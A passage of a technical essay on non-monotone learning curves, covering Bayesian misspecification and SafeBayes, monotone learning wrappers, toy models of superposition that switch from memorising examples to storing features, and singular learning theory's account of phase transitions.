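Loog and colleagues found a sawtooth curve for the absolute loss with a 10% share of the second point. Each (1, 1) point has as much influence as ten ordinary ones, so the slope is 1 if at least one example in eleven is of that kind and 10 otherwise. Each time n passes a multiple of eleven, the sample needs one more such point to reach the cutoff. Chen, Loog and Krijthe, in *Explaining Two Strange Learning Curves*, showed that this curve keeps going up and down forever. Regularisation does not reliably prevent rising curves either. With a 1% share, adding a ridge penalty of 0.01/n turned a squared-loss curve that never rose into one that did.

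Loog and colleagues also proved that estimating the variance of a normal distribution with a known mean can get worse with more data. Their proof uses data that are not normal, and they left open whether this can happen when the model is correct. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that the expected error never rises in that case. It proves the same for normal distributions in any number of dimensions, with unknown means and covariances. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs, and the two researchers supplied only questions and checks. The variance estimator chooses the variance that makes the observed data most probable. By the paper's formula, its average log loss exceeds the best possible by 0.82 after three examples, 0.36 after four and 0.23 after five, and each example helps less than the one before. For this estimator,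 a rise in the learning curve is good evidence that the data are not normal.

### Priors and noise models

That inference fails when the learner uses a prior, even if the model is correct. The fair-coin example, which Loog and Viering credit to Grünwald and Kotłowski's *Bounds on Individual Risk for Log-loss Predictors* (2011), uses a prior that treats every bias as equally likely. The second flip raises the expected log loss further, from 0.752 to 0.765. After ten flips it is 0.732, still higher than before the first flip.

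The first flip lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.637 on average over coins of every bias, weighted equally as the uniform prior assumes. Loog and Viering explain that this average can never rise if the prior is correct. Someone who doesn't know which coin they have is therefore still right to update on the flips.

A wrong noise model can do much more damage. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) tested Bayesian regression with 50 candidate inputs, only four of which affected the answer. The method averages over models that use different numbers of inputs, weighting each model by how well it explains the data. Every model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, which was true in one experiment, where the noise variance was 1/40. In the other, about half the examples, chosen by coin toss, were "easy" points whose inputs and answer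 were all exactly zero, and the rest had a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise was the same in both experiments, and the easy points lay exactly on the true line.

With uniform noise, the Bayesian method found the four-input model and predicted well. With easy points, it shifted its weight to models with more and more inputs as the data grew, and its squared error became far worse. It recovered only at very large sample sizes. Raising the number of candidate inputs to 100 made the recovery come much later, but made almost no difference when the noise assumption was correct. In a related experiment with polynomials, the same method improved and did well when the easy points, which were half the data, were left out of training.

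Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to a mismatch between log loss, which determines how Bayesian updating weights models, and squared error. No single model in the family can represent noise that vanishes at one place, but a mixture can come close. Many complicated models give similar predictions at that place and different ones elsewhere, so their combined prediction is narrow there and spread out everywhere else. The mixture therefore has a better log loss than the best single model, but its average prediction has a worse squared error. Ordinary Bayesian updating is fine here for someone who cares only about log loss.

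Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power η below 1, so that each example changes the weights less. In the polynomial experiment, it set η to about 0.4. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many examples to reach the same error as it did with uniform noise, as expected if half of them are uninformative. For a single ridge-type model, its predictions match those of ridge regression with a penalty of 1/η. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in some experiments and better in others. Choosing η by a standard Bayesian method instead worked very badly. Grünwald and van Ommen call their setup "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same problem.

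### Keeping the older model

A more general remedy is to keep the older model unless the newer one is better. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) presents three wrappers that do this for any classifier. The most careful one splits each new batch of data into training and validation examples. It switches to the new model only if a statistical test on the validation examples shows a significant improvement. After the test, the validation examples join the training set.

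They compared the wrappers with ordinary least-squares classification on two artificial problems, one that produces dipping and one that produces the peak near n = d. Averaged over the whole learning curve, the error rates were:

| Method | Dipping problem | Peaking problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.49 | 0.198 |
| Tuned ridge penalty | 0.49 | 0.147 |
| Wrapper with significance test | 0.38 | 0.208 |
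| Wrapper with cross-validation | 0.28 | 0.208 |

Tuning the penalty removed the peak but did not help with the dip. The wrappers helped with the dip but learned slightly more slowly on the peaking problem, where the newer model is eventually worth switching to. The significance test can also keep an old model permanently if the validation batches are too small to detect an improvement. Formally, a 5% test guarantees only a 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05%, chance of 150 rounds without a bad switch, though Viering and colleagues saw almost no bad switches in the experiments.

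A wrapper that only makes bad switches unlikely does not guarantee that the average error never rises. In 1996 Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi conjectured that no classifier could guarantee this and also reach the best possible error on every source of data. Pestov (2021), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, disproved the conjecture by constructing such a classifier for two-class problems. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022), in *Monotone Learning*, then showed how to convert any classification learner, for any number of classes, into one whose expected error rate never rises.

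Bousquet and colleagues also train on successively larger parts of the data and compare the results. Any comparison on a finite sample sometimes picks the worse model, which would raise the average error slightly. To offset this, they add random noise to the predictions and reduce it as the sample grows, so that the reduction lowers the error enough to make up for the occasional bad choice. For two classes, they first swap the labels if the model seems worse than guessing, because noise would otherwise improve it.

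The converted learner uses data less efficiently. With m examples, its error rate is guaranteed to be at most about what the original's was at some size between roughly m/30 and m, plus a term proportional to √(log m/m). For 10,000 examples, that size could be as small as about 333. A flat curve also satisfies the guarantee. In the three-cluster example, the original learner has an error rate of about 0.4 at every large size, so for large samples the theorem guarantees nothing better than 0.4. Bousquet and colleagues proved their result for error rates, and it doesn't cover regression.

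### From the rise back to its cause

Several causes produce similar curves, so a rise in error is easiest to interpret when compared with a second curve for which only one thing was changed. If switching from squared to hinge loss removes the rise, the objective caused it. If a richer model family removes it, the family was too narrow. In the three-cluster example, either change works because dipping requires both an unsuitable objective and a narrow family. If a tuned penalty removes the rise, as in the peaking benchmark, excessive sensitivity to the sample is a better explanation than a mismatch that more data makes worse. If the rise disappears when we average over problems drawn from the prior, the prior suited the original problem unusually well.

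These causes all concern how a learner relates to its data, so learners that work very differently can share them. For example, a network with one input, 100 hidden units and no nonlinear step has 301 parameters, counting a constant for each unit, but it can produce only straight lines. If we train it on the three-cluster data until its squared error is as low as possible, it gives the same line as ordinary regression with two parameters, as long as the sample contains at least two different inputs. Beyond the smallest samples, the two learning curves are identical and end at 0.4.

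The sample size at which error starts to rise also depends on the data. When the far cluster holds 10% of the examples, a sample is more likely than not to include a far point once n reaches 7. If we move nine tenths of that cluster to x = 1, n must reach 69 for this to happen, although the line still has two parameters. The error rate then eventually settles at 0.49.

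## Small networks opened up: from storing examples to storing features

Learners that work very differently can have the same learning curve, so some researchers have built networks small enough to inspect directly. Henighan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published one of the clearest examples in January 2023. Most of their plots show networks whose hidden layer has only two dimensions, so everything in that layer can be drawn on a flat page. These networks were tiny even by 2023 standards, and work from 2025 and 2026 has looked for similar structures in larger ones.

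The team began by asking how a language model stores text that it can recite word for word. Giving each passage its own neuron would work but would waste neurons, because the model recites only one passage at a time. Passages that never occur together could share neurons without interfering, which would make memorisation an ideal use of superposition.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two features are each either 0 or 1, and each is 1 with a small probability p, independently of the other. A network must store both in a single number and then recover them. In a simple scheme from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the network stores h = f₁ − f₂, then reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The scheme fails only when both features are 1, because they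 cancel and both outputs are 0. Its expected squared error is therefore 2p². A network that stored the first feature perfectly and always output 0 for the second would have an error of p. With p = 0.001, the superposition scheme's error is 500 times smaller.

The ReLU matters here. The best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Two dimensions can store more than two features. Three features can point in directions 120° apart, which gives each pair an overlap (the dot product of their unit vectors) of −½. When one feature is active, the network's raw output is 1 for that feature and −½ for the others, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so the network gives the same output as for an empty input. Five features can form a pentagon, but then neighbours have a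 positive overlap of 0.31, which ReLU does not remove. Adding a negative constant to each output before ReLU can cancel this overlap, but it also removes weak signals.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), found such arrangements in small networks trained on unlimited data. Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on limited data.

### The network and its training data

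Each input x is a list of 10,000 features. A feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so an input has about ten active features. The team then rescaled each input so that its squared values add up to 1. The network compresses the input to a hidden vector h = Wx with two entries, and tries to rebuild the input from it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has 2 rows and 10,000 columns, and column k is the network's direction for feature k. The list b holds one constant, called a bias, for each output. W and b together have 30,000 parameters.

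Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′ over T examples. Henighan and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps, each on the whole training set, with a weight decay of 0.01. In some experiments, they trained several networks from different starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training error. They thought that training for a long time and using the whole training set at every step were important to the results.

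Counting parameters gives little guidance about where such a network should break. Each example has 10,000 output values to match, so a plain count of equations puts the limit at three examples. But nearly all of those values are zero, and the ReLU turns any negative number into zero, so the network doesn't need to hit an exact number for them. Counting only the nonzero values raises the limit to about 3,000 examples.

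### Few examples: a polygon

With a small training set, the columns of W look randomly scattered, with no apparent features. But the hidden vectors of the training examples sit at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides, one example per corner.

This works because two random examples share a feature only about 1% of the time, which lets the network treat each whole example as though it were one very rare feature.

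To measure how much of the hidden layer an example occupies, Henighan and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where hᵢ is the hidden vector of example i, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all examples, including i. An example at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Two examples in exactly opposite directions have ½ each. The dimensionality of a feature has the same formula, with the columns of W in place of the hidden vectors.

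For a regular polygon of radius r, the top of the fraction is r². Each term in the sum is r²cos²θ, where θ is the angle between example i and example j. Since cos²θ = ½ + ½cos 2θ, and the cos 2θ terms cancel around any regular polygon with at least three corners, the sum is r²T/2. Each corner therefore gets

Dᵢ = r² / (r²T/2) = 2/T

and the T corners together use exactly the two available dimensions. Henighan and colleagues found that the measured values followed this formula closely while the training set was small.

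### What a larger polygon costs

More corners need longer vectors, and a short calculation gives the minimum length. Let xᵢₖ be the value of feature k in example i, and wₖ the column of W for that feature. To reproduce example i exactly, the network needs wₖ·hᵢ + bₖ = xᵢₖ for each active feature. For an example j without that feature, it needs wₖ·hⱼ + bₖ ≤ 0. Subtracting gives wₖ·(hᵢ − hⱼ) ≥ xᵢₖ. Now multiply both sides by xᵢₖ and add over all the features of example i. On the left, the sum of xᵢₖwₖ is hᵢ. On the right, the squares add up to 1. So if the two examples share no features,

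hᵢ · (hᵢ − hⱼ) ≥ 1

For neighbours on a circle of radius r, this becomes r²(1 − cos(360°/T)) ≥ 1. For large T, the smallest possible radius is about 0.225T.

| Examples T | Angle between neighbours | Dimensionality of each example | Smallest radius for an exact fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 72° | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 36° | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 12° | 0.067 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.020 | 22.5 |
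| 700 | 0.51° | 0.003 | 158 |

Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, the network could store any number of examples at right angles to each other. But storing more examples requires larger weights, whose squares add up to at least Tr², or roughly T³/20. Varma and colleagues expect this growth in memorising solutions, and weight decay works directly against it.

In the trained networks, the hidden vectors grew longer as the training set grew to about 30 examples, then stopped growing. If their length at 30 examples was close to the minimum in the table, networks trained on slightly more examples must have failed to fit their training sets exactly.

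### Many examples: a pentagon

With about 5,000 or more training examples, the columns of W become interpretable. Five features have long columns that form a pentagon, and the network largely leaves out the other 9,995. Each of the five has a dimensionality notably below 2/5, probably because the many small columns add up to a significant part of the denominator. The hidden vectors of the training examples also form a pentagon, because hardly any example contains more than one of the five features.

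With two hidden dimensions, the network has found real structure in the data. This generalising solution is easy to see in the weights, but it barely reduces the error on new data. A network that always outputs zeros has an error of exactly 1, since every input has a squared length of 1. Each feature accounts for 1/10,000 of that on average, so reproducing five features perfectly would reduce the error only to 0.9995.

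Two dimensions can also represent more than five features. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein removed the ReLU and trained a network with 100 features and two dimensions. Their loss counted only the output for one target feature per input and ignored false outputs for the others. In one network, 31 of the 100 features gave the highest output when presented alone, and with fewer distracting features the number easily passed 50. Readers objected that ignoring false outputs makes the task much easier. Roe and Goldstein agree that the loss accounts for much of the result, and call their findings tentative. Still, the number of features that a layer represents evidently depends on the training objective as well as the layer's size.

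### The messy middle

Between roughly 700 and 5,000 examples, neither plot shows a clean shape. The examples no longer form a polygon, no small group of features dominates yet, and both kinds of dimensionality are low. For each training-set size, Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different random training sets. The networks' average error on new data had a clear bump in this range.

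The bump reached about 1.01, or 1% worse than always outputting zeros. That 1% is small, but it is about twenty times the largest possible gain from the pentagon's five features.

All three kinds of break seem to occur in this one network, at different training set sizes. By the calculation above, the exact fit probably fails at some tens of examples. Error on new data starts to rise at around 700, and the generalising solution is in place by about 5,000. The bump alone would show that something had changed, but not that the network had switched from storing examples to storing features. The limit of 3,000 from counting nonzero values falls inside the messy range, but that range is so wide that many other guesses would too.

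The training histories are no tidier. Adam Jermyn, whose replication appears with the study, saw some networks with 10,000 examples pick up generalising features early in training and lose them by the end. Even in the small-data regime, training with two dimensions sometimes went wrong. Some networks put their examples on two circles of different sizes and failed to merge them. (Bayesian theory offers one account of which polygons training should favour.)

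Wider hidden layers make training more reliable, and the bump also appears with more than two hidden dimensions. The team varied the number of hidden dimensions and the number of examples together, and found regions where increasing either one raised the error. With four dimensions, lowering the weight decay made the bump larger, and raising it to 1.0, a hundred times the usual setting, removed the bump. Longer training also made the bump larger. These results resemble the linear case, where a ridge penalty removes the peak.

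In Jermyn's test of what sets the transition from storing examples to storing features, changing the weight decay did not change the dataset size at which features appeared. So even when the bump in the error curve is removed, the model may still switch completely from one internal solution to the other.

### Two replications

Jermyn's networks had the same three regimes but a much wider messy range, from about 100 examples to 20,000. The bump in error on new data differed even more, reaching 5,000 in his networks compared with 1.01 in the original. An error of 5,000 means the output typically misses the input by about 70 times the input's length. The largest biases in his networks were also roughly three times as large as in the original.

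In Jermyn's replication, the biases started out smaller overall than the weights and then overtook them, which fits the polygon calculation well. In the simplest exact solution, the biases are −(r² − 1)xᵢₖ, so they grow with the square of the radius, while the weights grow with the radius.

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, changed the setting to use 1,000 features, each zero with probability 0.99, which kept the average at ten active features per input. He again found the polygon, the pentagon and the bump. He also found double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the two layers.

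The replications support the claim that such networks switch from storing examples to storing features. They give much weaker support for inferring anything from the exact breaking point, because two attempts at the same experiment differed by a factor of seven in where the messy range begins and by a factor of four in where it ends.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows how easily training settings can distort results of this kind. Its networks had 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, so every feature could have its own direction. When features were zero 99% of the time, about 82% of them still appeared to be in superposition. Increasing the training from 1,500 steps to 8,000 removed the effect. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly. Both Jermyn and the original team trained for much longer than that, but their features were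 ten times rarer.

### Repeated examples push features out

Real datasets contain duplicates, so Jermyn also tested what happens when one example appears several times in a large training set. Two or three copies changed nothing. With five copies among 30,000 examples, the network represented the repeated example at one corner of the pentagon, replacing one of the five features. When more than five examples had many copies, the network stored five of them and no features.

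Jermyn gives a rough argument for how many copies this takes. Because the inputs are rescaled, each example contributes a squared length of 1, so T examples contribute T in total, or T/N for each of the N features. Learning one feature perfectly can therefore remove about T/N from the total error, while storing an example that appears R times can remove R. Storing the example is the better use of a corner when R is greater than T/N.

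For 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, T/N is 3, which agrees with the results for three and five copies. Tests over a wider range were noisier. For large T/N, the boundary was still proportional to T/N, but the constant was about 0.4 rather than 1. For small T/N, the networks needed more than T/N copies. Near the boundary, some networks stored the repeated example for part of training and then lost it.

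A mixed network like this both memorises and generalises, but this would be hard to detect from its error on new data, because losing one feature out of five raises the error by at most about 0.0001.

### Odd digits in a real dataset

Chris Olah, one of the study's authors, tried to find memorised examples in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody knows in advance what the features of such a network are, but the training examples are known, so their dimensionality is easier to study. The network had one hidden layer with 512 units. Because a memorised image probably activates some ordinary features as well, Olah used the largest dimensionality along any direction v:

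Dᵢ* = maxᵥ (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

Most images had similar values. A few had values almost 100 times as high, and these tended to be strangely drawn digits. Olah was tempted to think the network had stored them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Maximising the measure over directions gives Dᵢ* = hᵢᵀ(Σⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹hᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of the projection matrix H from least-squares regression with the hidden activations as inputs. These entries add up to the number of dimensions in use. If the activations span all 512 dimensions, the average over the 60,000 training images is 0.0085. An image with 100 times that average scores about 0.85, close to the maximum of 1, and has almost an entire direction to itself.

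But H only measures how unusual an image's activations are. Hobbhahn reproduced Olah's curve and found that the images came in much the same order in a network with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, as in the trained network. The images that the trained network misclassified were also spread fairly evenly across the range, although one would expect them to cluster at low values. H is good at finding odd images, but a high value isn't enough to show that the network stored the image during training.

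### Memorisation without polygons

The polygon is easy to read partly because the setting was chosen to produce it, with examples of equal length that barely overlap. Other small networks memorise in other ways.

*Computation in superposition* describes networks that learn which first names and surnames of eight famous athletes belong together. The researchers first built a six-neuron network by hand in which every neuron helps to recognise four of the athletes, so the names are in superposition. When they trained a network of the same size, only some neurons worked that way. Others used a method without superposition, in which each first name gets a number and the matching surname gets its negative. For example, "Babe" might be +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" is +2 and "Manning" −2. A correct pair adds up to zero. Any other total, such as 1 for "Peyton Ruth", activates a neuron that counts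 against the pair.

Two neurons are enough to store any number of pairs this way, as long as no name belongs to more than one pair. As with the polygon, the limit comes from numerical precision and training, so the number of neurons can't be inferred from the number of stored items.

Even a network that only memorises can be hard to interpret. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) trained a small network to reproduce a table of random bits, which has no pattern to learn. Its solution was spread across all its neurons. The network stored about 2 bits per parameter, while the best hand-built scheme in the report stored only 1.58, so the report couldn't fully explain the network's method.

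### The same contrast in larger networks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, found a similar contrast in diffusion models, which create images by removing noise from a random starting point in many steps. They analysed a two-layer network that removes noise from an image. They proved that, for well-separated data, when the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, training can settle on a solution in which each used column of weights is a scaled copy of one training example. When there are far more examples than hidden units, there is a solution whose columns instead capture the main directions of variation in each cluster of images. When the network was trained on 5 photographs of faces, its columns looked like those photographs, but when it was trained on 10,000, they showed general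 patterns.

These networks have enough hidden units to give each stored example its own, so they can memorise without superposition. A memorised image produces a spike in one unit, while a new image produces moderate activity in several. If the data contain duplicates, the theory allows a mixed solution that stores the duplicates and generalises on everything else, much as Jermyn saw in the toy network.

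The spikes also appear in full-sized models. Zhang and colleagues measured how uneven the internal activity of Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator from 2022, was for 500 memorised and 500 novel images. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the novel images, this measurement alone correctly flagged 96% of the memorised ones. The proofs cover networks with at least one hidden unit per example and networks with far fewer, but not the range in between, where the toy networks had their bump.

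*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the number of features in a network that showed grokking while learning to add numbers modulo 53. The network used many overlapping features while it memorised, and the number fell sharply just as it began to generalise. The dataset was fixed throughout training, so this result supports the link between internal structure and generalisation, but not a breaking point at any particular dataset size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that large language models represent many more features than they have dimensions, in quantitative agreement with a toy model of the same family.

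In language models, the two kinds of storage are mixed together. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated them in OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model with public training data. They sorted directions in the weights by curvature, meaning how sharply the average loss rises when the weights change along that direction. Changing a direction that many inputs depend on raises the average loss noticeably. If only one memorised passage depends on the direction, the loss on that passage rises a lot but the average barely changes.

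The separation was partial. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. When Merullo and colleagues removed the flatter directions, the model recited much less of its training data but kept most of its logical reasoning ability. It also became worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, which suggests these skills depend on narrow, specialised directions too, even when the model has not memorised the particular question.

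## Bayesian theory: how the favoured solution changes with sample size

Merullo and colleagues sorted the directions in a network's weights by how sharply the loss rises along them. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, uses similar geometry to compare whole solutions. It gives a formula for the training-set size at which one internal solution should replace another as the favoured one.

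The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. The learner starts with a prior probability for each setting and, after n examples, multiplies it by exp(−nL), where L is that setting's average log loss on the training set. Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the posterior. In this theory, a solution is a region of similar settings. Its share of the posterior depends on how well its best setting fits the data and how many other settings in the region fit nearly as well.

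### Counting the settings that work

In a neural network, many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, if we double the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit and halve the weights coming out of it, the network's output stays the same.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how scarce good settings are around a solution. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If there is one weight w and the loss is w², these settings form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. If there are d weights and each needs a precise value, λ = d/2. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of the loss a²b², which has two weights but is zero whenever either of them is zero, and its λ is only ½.

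A solution with a low λ is simple in that few of its weights need precise values. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the allowed excess loss is halved. With λ = 7, only one in 2⁷ = 128 of the weight settings within ε of the best loss is also within ε/2.

We can now estimate a solution's share of the posterior. Settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n have similar values of exp(−nL), so n examples can barely tell them apart. The volume of settings within 1/n of the best is proportional to n^(−λ), which makes the solution's share roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives its cost, which the theory calls free energy:

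Cost ≈ nL + λ log n + constant

The solution with the lowest free energy has the largest share of the posterior probability. The constant includes the prior and some smaller terms. The formula is reliable only when n is large.

If the model can describe the source exactly, its log loss on new data exceeds the best possible by about λ/n on average. For a regression with d weights, this excess is d/(2n). For large n, this agrees with the earlier formula for excess squared error, σ²d/(n − d − 1), after we divide that by 2σ² to convert it to log loss.

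Now compare a simple, inaccurate solution with a complex, accurate one. Let ΔL be the difference in their losses and Δλ the difference in their learning coefficients. The simple solution pays n·ΔL more for its errors, and the complex one pays Δλ·log n more for its complexity. If we ignore the constants, they tie when

n·ΔL = Δλ·log n

Going from 100 examples to 1,000 makes the left side ten times as large but the right side only 1.5 times as large. The simple solution can therefore be favoured when data is scarce, but not once there is enough data.

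The condition cannot be used when both solutions fit equally well. *Grokking* is roughly such a case, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the solution with the lower λ is then favoured once n is large enough. The two solutions tie where log n equals the difference in their constants divided by Δλ, so the breaking point is very sensitive to those constants. If Δλ is 1, adding 1 to the difference multiplies the breaking point by about 2.7. Another limitation is that the formula compares fixed weights, whereas a memorising network has to change its weights as examples are added.

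### From pentagon to hexagon

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out these quantities for a tiny version of the network Henighan and colleagues used. Their version has six features, two hidden dimensions and 18 parameters. Each input has exactly one active feature, with a value between 0 and 1.

One solution arranges five features as a pentagon and leaves out the sixth. Most of its 0.06874 loss comes from the missing feature, which is active a sixth of the time and has an average square of ⅓ when active, so it adds 1/18, or 0.0556. The other arranges all six as a hexagon. The features interfere with each other more, but the loss is lower, at 0.04819.

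Both values of λ are half the number of parameter directions that change the loss. In the hexagon, rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that do, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7.

With ΔL = 0.02055 and Δλ = 1.5, the simple condition puts the switch at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also estimated the constants from the prior. For a normal prior with variance 1, the estimate is half the sum of the squared weights and biases, which is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon. The hexagon needs larger weights, which the prior penalises much as weight decay would. Including the difference between the two constants, 2.75, moves the predicted switch to 601 examples, so ignoring the constants underestimates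 the breaking point by about a quarter.

| Examples n | Pentagon's extra loss | Hexagon's extra complexity | Hexagon's extra constant | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 2.8 | Pentagon, 730 to 1 |
| 400 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 2.8 | Pentagon, 34 to 1 |
| 601 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 2.8 | Even |
| 800 | 16.4 | 10.0 | 2.8 | Hexagon, 39 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 2.8 | Hexagon, 1,700 to 1 |

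The switch between internal solutions is sharp because their odds depend exponentially on the difference in their free energies. Error on new data falls when the switch happens. Neither solution fits its training set exactly.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior at a range of training-set sizes, using ten random datasets for each. They classified every sampled network by the number of corners in its polygon. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted 601. (Below about 400 examples the classification became unreliable.)

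The losses above are full squared errors, but the paper's probability model is exp(−½ × squared error), so its log loss is half the squared error. Halving ΔL moves the predicted switch to about 1,010 without the constants and 1,317 with them. I think the sampling used the full squared error, given the close match at 601. If it didn't, the formula was wrong by a factor of two.

Using the full squared error rather than half of it amounts to assuming a noise variance of ½ instead of 1, which makes each example count twice as much. By the same rough estimate, doubling the prior's standard deviation would move the switch from 601 to about 485, and halving it would move the switch to about 1,040. The two solutions, the pentagon and the hexagon, are the same in all of these cases.

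If we knew only the breaking point, the simple condition would give us the ratio of Δλ to ΔL, so we would have to measure the loss of each solution separately to find Δλ. With the correct ΔL and a switch between 600 and 700 examples, the condition gives a Δλ of 1.9 to 2.2. That suggests the hexagon pins down about four more parameters than the pentagon, when the true number is three. Including the constants gives a better range of 1.5 to 1.8. Even the exact λ would not identify the hexagon, because a variant of the pentagon that always outputs 1/12 for the missing feature, its average value, also has λ = 8.5.

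### Jumps during ordinary training

People usually train networks by gradient descent, which follows one setting of the weights and doesn't compute a posterior. Chen and colleagues trained the same network this way on 1,000 examples, starting near a square arrangement of four features. In some runs the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The flat stretches matched known polygons, and the estimated λ rose at each drop.

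They therefore proposed that when a network jumps from one solution to another during training, the posterior also switches between the same two solutions at some training-set size. Under this Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, both processes would move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones.

The hypothesis allows the Bayesian switch to happen at a different sample size from that of the training set in use. Some runs jumped from the pentagon to the variant with the constant output. By the cost formula, that variant has a higher posterior probability than the plain pentagon only above about 1,600 examples, and at 1,000 the pentagon is still about 30 times as probable. Also, not every Bayesian switch has a matching jump in training. The switch from the pentagon to the hexagon was the clearest in Chen and colleagues' posterior samples, but they never saw ordinary training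 make that jump. They suggest that it may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

The evidence is weakest for switches at small n, where the constants and the errors in the estimates of λ can matter as much as the main terms. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether a Bayesian switch exists for two of the observed jumps, both between squares with some features switched off. Their method for estimating λ also gave negative values for some of the simplest solutions, although a true λ is always positive.

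Later work has found the same pattern in a larger network. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the formula that combines loss and λ to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. They replaced loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. They trained a network to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid where the cheese was often in the top-left corner. The mouse first moved up and left at random, then went reliably to the corner, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, regret fell and the estimated λ rose. But during the final stage the estimated λ drifted down again in every run while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so a change in λ doesn't always mean that the network does anything differently.

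A test of timing gave weaker results. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The time they took to switch was only loosely related to the change in their free energy. In the toy superposition network, the direction of the relation depended on the method used to detect jumps, and Lakkapragada called that result inconclusive.

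No one yet knows whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. In September 2026 Levine called this "a central open question" and included a version of it in a list of problems for mathematicians.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with random noise added at every step. Consider the loss x⁴y², which is zero along both axes. The points where y = 0 have λ = ½, and the points where x = 0 have λ = ¼. If the weights start on the line y = 0, the noise moves them along it, with an average pull towards the origin that grows like 2/x as they get closer. Once they reach the origin, they switch to the line x = 0 and stay on it. In this example, noisy training drifts towards the simpler solution, the one with lower λ, even though the loss is zero everywhere on this path.

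Larsson derives a likely limit for such motion under general conditions but does not prove that the training process converges to it. The result needs a very smooth loss function, so it doesn't cover networks with ReLU units, such as the toy model. It also concerns a fixed dataset, so it doesn't show how the favoured solution changes as the dataset grows.

### Measuring the response to a small change

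Finding a breaking point can require training networks at many dataset sizes. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how each part of a trained network responds to a slight change in the data. They call this response a susceptibility.

Suppose we mix a small share h of legal documents into a language model's training data. We choose some quantity φ that describes one part of the network, and ask how quickly its posterior average changes as h rises from zero. For an attention head, a part that carries information from earlier words to later ones, φ is the extra loss that results from varying that head's weights alone. Up to a scaling factor, the susceptibility is

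χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where Cov is the covariance and ΔL is now the loss on legal documents minus the loss on the usual data. Nobody has to retrain the network to compute this. Researchers sample many slightly altered copies of it, favouring those with low loss, and check whether φ and ΔL rise and fall together.

The same calculation works for a single word in its context. If changes to a head that raise the overall loss also make that word less likely, the head probably helps to predict the word, and the susceptibility is negative once the head's average is subtracted. A positive value suggests that the head hinders prediction of the word.

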